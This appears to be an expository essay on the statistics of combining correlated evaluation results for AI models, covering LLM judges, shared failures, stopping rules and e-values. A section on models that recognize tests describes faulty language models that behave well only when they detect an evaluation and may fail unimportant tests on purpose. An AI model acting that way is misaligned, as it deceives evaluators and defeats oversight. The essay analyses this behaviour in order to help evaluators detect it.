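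More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. One method estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another weighted the judges by their measured accuracy. Neither recovered more than 11% of the shortfall against independent voting on any dataset. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, recovered 21% on one dataset but made the panel less accurate on another. Correct weighting prevents overconfidence, but it can't replace the independent evidence missing from the judges' votes.

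The figure of 2.18 applies to these judges and these items. In all of Kohli's tasks, judges chose between fixed answers, so the correlation could differ when they grade essays, code or long conversations. Items that divided the annotators are not the main reason for the low figure, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with more clear-cut answers.

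### Chains of reports

In Kohli's panel, every judge reported directly to the person doing the counting. But often the decision-maker hears only from someone who has already combined other people's reports. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) add such a person to the storm example: a third friend, Danny, who listens to Alex and Jessie and then makes his own prediction. We hear only from Danny, and we want to know how much less his prediction should count if Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast.

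Pilditch and colleagues first try a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows between variables that depend on each other and a table of probabilities for each variable. In Danny's table, he predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends do, 50% if only one does and 30% if neither does. With these numbers, his prediction counts the same whether or not the friends shared a forecast. The researchers conclude that the network can't show the effect of the dependence unless we put that effect into Danny's table.

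That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the example's numbers. Since 70, 50 and 30 are evenly spaced, only the average number of friends who predict a storm matters, and sharing a forecast doesn't change that average. Suppose instead that Danny predicts a storm 90% of the time if both friends do and 10% of the time otherwise. His prediction of a storm then makes one 72% likely if the friends heard separate forecasts and 69% likely if they heard the same one, even though Danny's table is the same in both cases.

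Their broader argument still holds. We have to build into the network how Danny actually responds to his friends, and we can't use it to work out how he ought to respond. If Danny tries to correct for the shared forecast, we have to know how well he does it before we can interpret his report.

The difficulty grows when people talk to each other repeatedly. Alex may hear his own prediction back from Danny and take it as confirmation. Standard Bayesian networks don't allow such loops, though there may be technical ways around this. In most real groups, nobody knows who has spoken to whom. Pilditch and colleagues add that recovering the original evidence from the messages quickly becomes too large a problem to compute, even for ideal reasoners who know the whole network.

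They suggest some partial remedies. If a witness says that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 p.m., rather than just that someone saw a bear, listeners can recognize the same sighting when they hear of it again. An evaluator could similarly identify the transcripts and earlier findings that a report relies on. A reader of two such reports could then see where they overlap, even if she couldn't calculate exactly how much to discount for the overlap.

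### When nobody knows the dependence

A decision-maker who knows only the accuracy of each test can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose test A is right 90% of the time and test B 70%, on faulty and sound models alike, and she doesn't know how their results are related. A sound model passes both tests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and a faulty one with a probability between 0 and 0.1. Two passes therefore have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the model was equally likely to be sound or faulty before testing, it is now at least 85.7% likely to be sound. If A passes the model and B fails it, the ratio is at least 2, so the model is at least 66.7% likely to be sound.

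A's verdict is more likely right than wrong at both bounds, so it is the better bet whatever the dependence between the tests. But the developer can't be sure of having the 93.75% confidence she needs for release, so if she wants a guarantee she should hold the model. The lower bound of 85.7% is below the 90% that A's pass warrants alone. This could happen if B passed every faulty model that A had wrongly passed, but only two-thirds of the sound models that A had passed. If the developer is sure that a pass from B never counts against a model that has passed A, the lower bound rises to 90%.

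With more tests, worst-case bounds soon become useless. If three tests are each right 70% of the time, then in the worst case a sound model would pass all three only 10% of the time and a faulty one would pass all three 30% of the time, so three passes would be evidence of a fault.

Engineers who combine sensor readings have conservative rules for this situation. *Covariance intersection* merges two estimates with unknown correlation by taking a weighted average of the information in each, rather than adding it as one could if the estimates were independent. The *cautious rule* does a similar job for bodies of evidence that may overlap. Shao and colleagues point out that both protect against double counting, because combining a report with a copy of itself gives back the original report. However, both discard evidence when the sources really are separate. A weighted average of the likelihood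 ratios of A and B could never exceed A's 9, so the developer would get no benefit from B even if B were blind.

If the developer has models she already knows to be faulty or sound, she can measure the dependence instead of guarding against every possibility. Suppose she runs both tests on 500 faulty and 500 sound models, and B's tester copies A's result 60% of the time. A should flag about 450 of the faulty models and 50 of the sound ones. B's tester should also flag about 396 of those 450 faulty models and 36 of those 50 sound ones. These agreement rates are 88% and 72%, so their ratio is 1.22. The developer can calculate this without knowing that copying caused the dependence.

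This estimate is uncertain because A wrongly flagged only 50 sound models. B agreed on 36 of them, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, and B's agreement could be worth anything from about 1.1 to 1.5. That range is narrow enough to reject the blind value of 2.33, but a more accurate test A would leave even fewer mistakes to study. For a large panel, where most exact patterns of votes are rare, she can group cases by the number of judges who agree, as in the table of Kohli's results. The resulting percentages apply only if faults are about as common in real use as in the measured cases.

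Evaluators can also measure whether an instruction such as "count each source once" helps a particular model. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on cases where the truth is known, and comparing the average squared error of its probabilities. The test should use the same prompt as the real evaluation. When they changed the sentence that told Claude Haiku 5.5 how to format its answer and reran the problems at a later date, the number of answers that matched the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

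## When one more favourable result should lower confidence

Under the worst-case bounds, three passes from weak tests could be evidence of a fault, but only if the tests were related in a very contrived way. A pass can also lower confidence under a more ordinary kind of dependence. A small chance of a *shared failure*, where a single problem makes several tests go wrong together, is enough.

### A battery that sometimes passes everything

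Suppose that each test in a battery is right 90% of the time, and that the results are conditionally independent as long as the battery works. With probability 1%, however, the battery is broken and passes every model on every test. The grading script might, for example, record a pass whenever it can't find the model's answer. A run of n straight passes then has a likelihood ratio in favor of a sound model of

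(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

The table assumes that the model was equally likely to be sound or faulty before testing.

| Straight passes | Likelihood ratio for "sound" | Probability that the model is sound | Probability that the battery is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 89.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 40.8 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 66.6 | 98.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 65.3 | 98.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 59.4 | 98.3% | 3.3% |
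| 20 | 13.0 | 92.9% | 14.2% |

If the battery could never break, four passes would give a ratio of 9⁴, or 6,561. Because it can, the ratio peaks after three passes and falls after the fourth.

If a faulty model has passed three tests, the battery is probably broken (91%) and will pass it again. The model's chance of a fourth pass is 91.9%. If a sound model has passed three tests, the battery almost certainly works. A working battery fails sound models 10% of the time, so the model's chance of a fourth pass is only 90.1%. A fourth pass is therefore slightly more likely if the model is faulty.

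The decline is slow at first, but it can change a decision. With the earlier threshold of 93.75% confidence, the developer should release a model with no fails if it has passed 2 to 18 tests, and hold it back if it has passed 19 or more.

Another pass can lower confidence only if a shared failure is possible and a broken battery passes models more often than a working one passes sound models. This means sound models must sometimes fail a working test. If they always passed, the ratio would climb toward 100 and never fall. If a broken battery passed models only 80% of the time, every further pass would raise confidence.

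A failed test can strengthen the case for a model, because a broken battery passes every model. Three passes and one fail have a ratio of 9³/9 = 81, which is higher than any number of passes without a fail can reach. The effect remains even if a broken battery occasionally fails a model. If it did so on 1 test in 100, four passes and one fail would have a ratio of about 350, compared with 62 for five passes.

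This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about averages calculated before anyone sees the result. After three passes, the model is 98.52% likely to be sound. A fourth pass would lower this to 98.49% and a fail would raise it to 98.78%, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 98.52%. The example also doesn't give the developer a reason to run 20 tests and quote only the first three.

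### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analyze the same effect in archaeology, criminal justice and cryptography. Their first example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive tests in a row raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. After 20 in a row, the probability is down to about 62%, and further positive tests lower it toward 50%.

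The level at which confidence settles depends on how the failure affects the test. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80%. If the test could still distinguish slightly between contaminated pots from the two countries, confidence would fall for a while, then rise toward certainty as results accumulated.

The second example is a police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. In the experiment that supplied the figures, 48% of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when the culprit was present, and 80% picked somebody when the culprit was absent. Gunn and colleagues spread those mistaken picks evenly over six people, so an innocent suspect has a 13% chance of being picked. They suppose that some parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the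 suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

If 1% of identity parades are biased and half of suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses unanimously identify the suspect, so it never reaches 95%. Even if only 1 parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

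These results require the bias to affect every witness at once. If the police instead organized a separate parade for each witness, each with its own 1% risk of bias, every identification would multiply the odds of guilt by about 3.7, and confidence would keep rising. The risk to any single witness is the same in both cases, so the fall in confidence comes from the witnesses sharing the same bias.

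Gunn and colleagues also discuss an old rule of Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to convict. A court of that size, the Sanhedrin, tried most capital cases. In their model, a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, figures they borrow from research on juries. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are biased, guilt is about 99.98% likely when 18 of the 23 judges vote to convict, 79% likely when 22 do, and only 59% likely when all 23 do.

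Gunn and colleagues conclude that the rule has a sound statistical basis. But under the same model, even a conviction by a bare majority of 13 to 10 is about 99.99% certain to be correct, which is hard to believe of any court. This figure assumes that judges in unbiased trials decide independently, and Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that judges who talk to each other would not. The Talmud passage they quote also gives a different reason for the rule: the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense.

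Their last example is a test that cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. Each run accepts every prime and rejects a composite number (one that isn't prime) at least 75% of the time, so a composite number passes k runs with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 runs this is 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target. However, a memory error could change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target, and further runs can't reduce it. After about 21 runs, a memory error is the more likely explanation for accepting a composite number.

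Because primes always pass, extra runs never lower confidence here, though they soon stop raising it. Error-detecting memory remedies this. Even a simple check every tenth of a second reduces the false-acceptance rate to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

### Safety arguments for software

The evidence in these examples came from repeating one kind of test. Some safety standards instead recommend supporting a claim about software with two quite different arguments, in the hope that a weakness in one won't affect the other. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how much the second argument adds.

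In Littlewood and Wright's example, the claim is that a safety system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the times it is needed. One argument for this rests on thousands of test runs without a failure, and the other on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The testing argument could go wrong if the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, misses failures. The proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. A misunderstanding about what the system should do could easily cause errors in both the oracle and the specification, so an expert who doubts one has reason to doubt the other. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assume that a system always passes its tests when the oracle is wrong, and that the proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong.

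The second argument usually increases confidence in the claim. With one set of beliefs, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%. But when doubts about the oracle and the specification are very highly correlated, a successful proof slightly lowers the confidence that failure-free testing had produced. Littlewood and Wright say such a high correlation may be implausible.

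Testing alone can also lower confidence. In another of their examples, the expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, but her confidence falls to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. If the specification is right, she expects the system to fail about 4 times in 10,000, which is low enough to satisfy the claim but should still produce about seven failures in that many tests. If the specification is wrong, she expects the system to fail about a third of the time and thinks the oracle is almost certainly wrong too. A good system with a working oracle would be unlikely to pass every test, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

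Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for cases like this one and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The example shows that the effect can be large, but not how common it is.

Such examples depend on detailed beliefs that few assessors could justify. Salako and Zhao (2022) address this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by asking the assessor for only a few beliefs, such as how confident she is that the software meets a demanding target and how likely it is that successive runs are correlated. They then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

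If the assessor thinks that successes might be positively correlated, and is sure that the software has at least some faults, failure-free runs first raise and then lower the lowest confidence consistent with her beliefs. In the worst case, the system is slightly too unreliable but its runs all turn out the same way, so a million successes provide no more evidence than one. This could happen if the test cases were all easy or the oracle missed failures. In one calculation with 100,000 failure-free runs, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 5 in 100,000. If she instead gives positive correlation a 0.35% chance, she can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

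If the software may be free of faults, as the simple protection system of a nuclear reactor might be, the lowest confidence rises to a ceiling instead of declining. Perfect software never fails a test, so one of the conditions for a decline is missing. With a 70% prior chance of perfection and a 10% chance of positive correlation, the ceiling is about 87.5%. Salako and Zhao think this exception won't help developers of self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning and can't be expected to be faultless.

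As in the battery example, a few failures can help. A mix of successes and failures rules out the possibility that all the runs had to turn out the same way, so a long enough run of successes after a few failures can bring the lowest confidence close to 100%. This may take an enormous amount of testing, and each additional failure increases the amount considerably.

These are worst-case figures, so a fall in them doesn't mean every assessor should become less confident. An assessor with good evidence that the test cases were representative and the oracle worked could rule out the pessimistic explanations. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to get this evidence before starting a long series of tests.

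### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Using different kinds of tests can guard against a shared failure. Philosophers call the general idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found counterexamples to it in 2002 and 2003, which started a dispute about how to model an unreliable source.

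In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable or answers at random. In a simplified case, a source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time whatever the truth is. Two yeses from separate sources have a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Two yeses from a single source are less varied but stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3.8, because a random source would rarely say "yes" twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable.

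François Claveau replied in 2013 that it is strange for two reports to share a source's unreliability but not the direction of its errors. He assumed instead that an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer. In the simplified case, a second "yes" from the same source then adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 1.6 and two separate sources give stronger support. Claveau still found exceptions when sources were partly independent, but only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. He suggested reading the thesis as a claim about sources that we have some reason to trust.

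Claveau and Grenier undermined that defense in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. They kept the fixed biases but took into account that tests often look for a consequence of the hypothesis rather than for the hypothesis itself. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50% and the source is 75% likely to be reliable. A consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. After the source reports one such consequence, the hypothesis is 79% likely. If the same source then reports a second, different consequence, the probability falls to 67%, whereas repeating the first test would have left it at 79%.

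Each of the two consequences is rare even when the hypothesis is true, so a source that reports both is more likely to be biased toward positive reports. The probability of this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. Something similar could happen with a single AI judge that looks for signs of a hidden goal in a model. If most models with such a goal show few of the signs, a judge that reports one sign after another may be flagging everything.

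Claveau and Grenier found such reversals at every level of trust in the source. However, when testing the same consequence twice is compared with testing two fully independent ones, reversals occur only if a consequence is better at ruling a hypothesis in than at ruling it out. In their model, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more strongly than one source used twice, so exceptions to the value of independent sources arise only when the sources are partly independent.

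Across all the combinations of numbers they tried, more variety helped at least about three times as often as it didn't, so they keep the thesis as a rule of thumb. That ratio isn't the probability that the rule will work in practice, since some combinations are surely more common than others.

In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes object that the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Claveau treat an unreliable instrument as giving no relevant information, and leave out the random errors that even reliable instruments make. When they changed both assumptions, the variety-of-evidence thesis still failed in some cases, but considerably fewer. In *Variety of Evidence*, Landes (2018) defined variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and also found that the thesis held in many models but not all.

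The dispute undermines the assumption that a second favorable result must add support because it came from a different kind of test. If the same judge or grading script produced both results, the second may mostly be evidence about the judge or script. But the dispute gives evaluators little reason to avoid varied tests.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model may recognize that it is being tested, for instance because the scenario is far-fetched or its documents are obviously invented. A faulty model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass every behavioral test in a battery. Using different scenarios, or judges that don't share errors, won't expose the fault if the model recognizes every scenario as a test.

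This is a shared failure, but it differs from a broken grading script. A sound model has no faulty behavior to conceal, so recognizing a test needn't make it more likely to pass. Suppose that 1% of faulty models recognize the whole battery and pass everything, while sound models pass each test 90% of the time whether or not they recognize it. The likelihood ratio in favor of "sound" again peaks after three passes, at about 66, and is about 12 after 20. With the broken battery, the ratio can never fall below 1, but here it does at the 44th pass, and from then on an unbroken record of passes is evidence that the model is faulty.

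That reversal would matter less for tests that sound models almost never fail. The more general problem is that a clean record can establish only so much. If 20% of faulty models would recognize the battery and pass everything, the ratio peaks at 3.9 after two passes, which warrants about 80% confidence that the model is sound. Even if sound models never failed a test, the ratio couldn't exceed 1/0.2 = 5, or 83% confidence. To reach the 93.75% she needs for release, the developer must know that fewer than 1 in 15 faulty models would recognize the battery and pass everything, and more tests from the same battery can't replace that knowledge.

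A developer could try to measure the problem by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but the same average rate, such as 20%, can fit cases where repeated passes provide very different amounts of evidence. If faulty models recognize each test independently with a probability of 20%, each pass is weaker evidence but the evidence still accumulates, and three passes have a likelihood ratio of 33. If 20% of faulty models recognize every test and the rest recognize none, three passes have a ratio of only 3.6.

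| How faulty models recognize tests | Ratio after one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| each test independently, with probability 20% | 3.2 | 10.3 | 33.2 |
| 20% of models recognize every test, the rest none | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The count can also mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing about it, or write about it and behave no differently. So the developer also needs to know whether recognition changes behavior. She could compare how the same model behaves in versions of a scenario that are more and less obviously tests. If it behaves worse in the more realistic versions, she should give little weight to its passes on the obvious ones.

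An occasional fail is less reassuring here than in the battery example. A grading script that passes everything never produces a fail, but a model that recognizes tests could fail an unimportant one on purpose. To treat a fail as a sign that the other results are genuine, the developer would need some reason to think a faulty model wouldn't do this.

An evaluator will usually gain more by making the tests harder to recognize than by adding more of them. Reducing the share of faulty models that recognize the whole battery from 20% to 1% would raise the likelihood ratio after three passes from 3.6 to 66. She could also add a test that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, such as an examination of its internal activity. That test may have other faults, but a model wouldn't automatically pass it by recognizing the scenario and behaving well.

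## When earlier results decide which test comes next

Examining a model's internal activity takes time and skilled people, so a developer may do it only for models whose earlier results justify the effort. Those results then determine which evidence is collected, even if every tester is blind. Choosing tests this way can save a great deal of work and need not distort the likelihood ratio of the results, but it does change the false alarm rate of conventional significance tests.

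### Follow-up tests

In *parallel testing*, every model takes both tests, while in *serial testing*, the result of one test determines whether a model takes the other. Suppose the developer wants a single verdict from tests A and B of the running example. She can report a fault only if both tests detect it, or whenever either test does.

| Rule for reporting a fault | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models that need B, out of 1,000 |
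|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it (B not used) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Both A and B find it | 63% | 97% | 500 |
| Either A or B finds it | 97% | 63% | 500 |

Suppose half of the models are faulty, test A flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, and test B flags 70% and 30%, independently of A. A rule that requires two positives flags 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of faulty models and 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of sound ones. A rule that requires only one flags 97% and 37%. Under either rule, serial testing gives the same verdicts as parallel testing but needs B for only half of the models, because B can be skipped after a negative A if two positives are required, or after a positive A if one is enough.

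When half of the models are faulty, both rules are right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for A alone. Requiring two positives is better than using A alone when faults are rare. If one model in ten is faulty, that rule is right 93.6% of the time, and 70% of its positive verdicts are correct, compared with half of A's.

The developer's release decision follows the other rule: she holds a model back if either test finds a fault. B was worth 0.09 per model to her, less than the 0.10 it would cost to run on every model. But B can't change her decision on models that fail A, so she loses nothing by running it only on the 500 that pass. This reduces the cost to 0.05 per model, averaged over all the models, and leaves her with a net gain of 0.04 per model.

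When a test's results decide which models get a follow-up, it is harder to measure how accurate that test is. Suppose that only a full investigation reveals whether a model is faulty, and that the developer investigates only the models A flags, which are 450 faulty ones and 50 sound ones. Every model she investigates, faulty or sound, has tested positive. A therefore appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, although both are really 90%. Medical statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*.

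She can correct it by also investigating a random tenth of the models that A passed. She can expect to find about 5 faulty and 45 sound ones. Each stands for ten models, so she counts them as 50 and 450 and recovers the right figures. This works because she knows exactly how A's result affected each model's chance of being investigated.

B's accuracy on the models that A has flagged can also differ from its accuracy over all models. In the earlier case where A and B share a cause of failure, B's sensitivity and specificity are both 70% over all models, but on flagged models its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 50%. Those figures don't apply to models that A has passed, where B's sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 72%.

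### Stopping when the results look good

A developer can also let the results decide how many tests to run. Suppose she compares a new version of a model with the old one, and the two are equally safe. She tests them in five equal batches. After each batch she checks whether the difference so far is *significant at the 5% level*, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. With a single check at the end, she would wrongly announce a difference 5% of the time. If she checks after every batch and stops at the first significant difference, she would do so about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if the five checks used separate data, but hers is lower because each check includes the results of earlier batches. If she kept testing and checking forever, she would be certain to find a significant difference eventually, as Zhou, Vossler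 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

The likelihood ratio behaves differently. Let x stand for the results so far and y for the result of the next test. For a hypothesis H,

probability of x, then the decision to run that test, then y = P(x | H) × P(decision | x) × P(y | H, x)

The developer decided on the basis of x alone, so the middle factor is the same whether H is true or false and cancels from the ratio. This leaves the chain rule's product for the same tests run in a fixed order. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) uses this argument for series of medical studies, where one team's findings influence whether another team runs a further trial.

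The likelihood ratio needs no correction even if a developer stops testing only when she likes the results. Suppose she repeats a test that is right 70% of the time, with conditionally independent results, until passes outnumber fails by two. Each fail cancels a pass, so any such record has a likelihood ratio of (7/3)² = 49/9 in favor of "sound". Someone who knew only that she had stopped would get the same ratio, because a sound model eventually gets two passes ahead with probability 1 and a faulty one with probability 9/49, or 18.4%. Starting from even odds, this ratio warrants 84.5% confidence that the model is sound, which already accounts for faulty models that get two passes ahead by chance.

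Letting the results decide when to stop also saves tests. If she stops as soon as either verdict leads by four, she is right 96.7% of the time and runs 9.3 tests on average. With a fixed number of tests, she would need 19 for the same accuracy. Her stopping rule is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

### Does the stopping rule matter?

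Rochefort-Maranda (2017), in *The Principle of Total Evidence and Classical Statistical Tests*, describes two statisticians who want to know whether a coin favors heads. Each of them gets five heads and then a tail. One had planned to toss the coin six times. The other had planned to stop at the first tail, or after six tosses at most. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test, here that the coin is fair, is true. The first statistician's p-value is 0.109, which is not significant. Rochefort-Maranda gives the other's as 0.016, which is. (That is the probability of this exact sequence. Adding the more extreme result of six heads makes it 0.031, still below 5%.)

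The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the ratio is 4.2 in favor of that alternative. According to the *likelihood principle*, results bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes them, so the two statisticians have equally strong evidence. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whom Rochefort-Maranda quotes, hold that an experimenter's private intentions don't affect what the results support. On their view, a significance test violates the requirement of total evidence by including something that isn't evidence.

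Rochefort-Maranda answers that both statisticians have ignored some of their evidence. Both know the number of heads and the order of the tosses, but each based a test on only one of these. This reply is not fully convincing, because even if both used the complete sequence, they would still have to decide which other sequences count as more extreme, and the plan determines which sequences could have occurred. He leaves the choice between the two tests to a further theory of evidence.

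The philosopher Elliott Sober had a different complaint, that p-values discard detail. If a coin lands heads 4 times in 20 tosses, the p-value describes the result only as falling in a range that includes 4. Bengt Autzen replied in 2016 that often nothing is lost. In a one-sided test of the average of normally distributed data, one can calculate the sample average from the p-value, and the sample average contains all the information in the data about the true average. A two-sided p-value doesn't show the direction of the deviation, so Autzen preferred one-sided tests. Rochefort-Maranda objects that a one-sided test can miss a large deviation in the other direction, and that an investigator who can't rule out that direction should test for both. Autzen's defense also doesn't solve the stopping problem. Calculating the sample average from a p-value requires the number of observations, and when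 the results determine that number, the p-value depends on the stopping rule.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo is the best-known defender of the other side. In *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence* (2000), she argues that results which fit a hypothesis are good evidence for it only if it has passed a *severe* test. This means that the whole procedure, from collecting the data to analyzing them, would have been very unlikely to produce so good a fit if the hypothesis were false. One of her examples is Joseph Weber, who announced in the late 1960s that he had detected gravity waves. Critics suspected that he had looked through his data before deciding what would count as a signal, and a procedure that allows this will probably produce an apparent signal even from pure noise. By the same standard, a significant result is weak evidence if the developer would have kept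 testing until she got one.

Likelihood ratios and error rates are different quantities, but a person who uses likelihood ratios also has some protection against error. In 1996 Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian could *reason to a foregone conclusion*, by designing an experiment that was certain to raise her probability for a hypothesis. With ordinary probabilities she can't. As in the example of the broken battery, her possible later probabilities average out to her present one, so they can't all be higher. (The argument can fail for "improper" priors, which spread probability evenly over an infinite range.)

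There is also a limit on how often the evidence can favor a false hypothesis. If a model is faulty, the probability that the likelihood ratio for "sound" ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long testing continues. The developer who waited for a lead of two passes reached a ratio of 49/9 for 9/49 of the faulty models, which is exactly the limit. Someone who demands a ratio of 20 will reach it for at most 5% of faulty models, on average, which is a guarantee much like the one Mayo wants and doesn't require a stopping plan. But the limit applies only if both hypotheses were fixed before the results came in, so it doesn't protect against the mistake that Weber's critics suspected.

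### When the choice does mislead

The argument for ignoring the choice of tests assumes that the decision-maker sees every result on which the choice depended. Suppose a developer runs B up to five times on a model, stops at the first pass, and reports only that pass. A sound model passes at least once in 99.8% of cases and a faulty one in 83.2%, so the reported pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A reader who thinks B was run only once will use 2.33 instead.

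Hidden information can cause larger errors. Suppose the developer runs A on every model, keeps the results private, and orders B only for models that A has flagged. A reader who sees only that a model passed B will be 70% confident that it is sound. The correct figure is 20.6%, because the developer ordered B only after A had flagged the model. If the reader could also see A's result, they would reach 20.6% without needing to know why the developer ran B.

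Conventional tests can go wrong even when researchers publish everything. A meta-analysis pools several studies of one question. Researchers are more likely to repeat a study if it found something, so a long series of studies tends to begin with encouraging results, and pooling them will overestimate the effect. Ter Schure and Grünwald call this *accumulation bias*. It differs from publication bias, where researchers hide disappointing studies. Under accumulation bias, some studies never take place, and although each one that does is an unbiased test, the series as a whole is biased.

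In their example, another study always follows a significant positive result and never follows a significant negative one. An inconclusive result leads to another study 10% of the time if it comes from the first study and 2% of the time if it comes from a later one. If there is no real effect, the share of pooled analyses that wrongly find one rises quickly with the length of the series. The last column shows how many series reach each length under the same assumptions.

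| Studies in the series | Pooled 5% tests that wrongly find an effect | Series that get this far, per million with no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 120,000 |
| 3 | 23% | 5,280 |
| 4 | 40% | 232 |
| 5 | 53% | 10 |

ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme values to make the effect visible, so these aren't estimates for real research. The last column helps explain why likelihood ratios survive. More than half of the five-study series are misleading, but hardly any hypotheses without a real effect ever produce one.

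Correcting the p-values would require knowing exactly how each result affected the chance of a further study. Ter Schure and Grünwald think nobody will ever know this, and that keeping researchers ignorant of earlier findings would waste a great deal of research. They offer two alternatives based on likelihood ratios. An analyst can combine the ratio with an estimate of how many of the field's hypotheses are true, or announce an effect only when the ratio reaches 20, which keeps the share of false hypotheses ever announced as true below 5%. That share includes all the series that ended after one study, so it is a poor guide to the error rate among long series alone.

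### Multiplying evidence from tests chosen along the way

The *e-value*, a more general tool than the likelihood ratio, has become popular in the past few years. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a test statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the *null hypothesis*, the one under test, is true. A likelihood ratio against the null is an e-value because, as noted earlier, its expected value is 1 if the null is true. One can think of an e-value as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect a profit, so a large payout is evidence against the null.

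A high e-value is rare under the null. If an e-value reaches c with probability p, its average is at least p × c. Under the null that average is at most 1, so p is at most 1/c.

Now suppose that an evaluator designs each test after seeing the earlier results. Let E(t) be the e-value from test t, and let M(t) be the product of the first t e-values, with M(0) = 1. The one requirement is that each test is valid given the past: if the null is true, then whatever the earlier results were, the average of E(t) given those results is at most 1. Then

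average of M(t) given the earlier results = M(t − 1) × average of E(t) given the earlier results ≤ M(t − 1)

Averaged over the earlier results, the average of M(t) is at most the average of M(t − 1), which is at most the average of M(t − 2), and so on back to M(0), which is 1. The product is therefore an e-value too. How the evaluator chose test t doesn't matter, because the requirement concerns only what can happen afterward.

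The limit of 1/c still holds if she checks the product after every test. If she stops testing the first time the product reaches c, the final product is still an e-value, so it reaches c with probability at most 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns against citing it to justify changing later experiments, since by itself it covers only the decision when to stop. She can redesign the next test because each test is required to be valid given the past.

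In this example, a developer has three tests, and the null hypothesis is that the model is faulty. Test C is right 80% of the time, and its results are conditionally independent of those of A and B. The developer starts with B. If the model passes B, she runs A, then C only if the model fails A. If the model fails B, she runs C, then A only if the model passes C.

| Results, in order | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Product of e-values |
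|---|---|---|---|
| B pass, A pass | 0.630 | 0.030 | 21.0 |
| B pass, A fail, C pass | 0.056 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| B pass, A fail, C fail | 0.014 | 0.216 | 0.06 |
| B fail, C pass, A pass | 0.216 | 0.014 | 15.4 |
| B fail, C pass, A fail | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| B fail, C fail | 0.060 | 0.560 | 0.11 |

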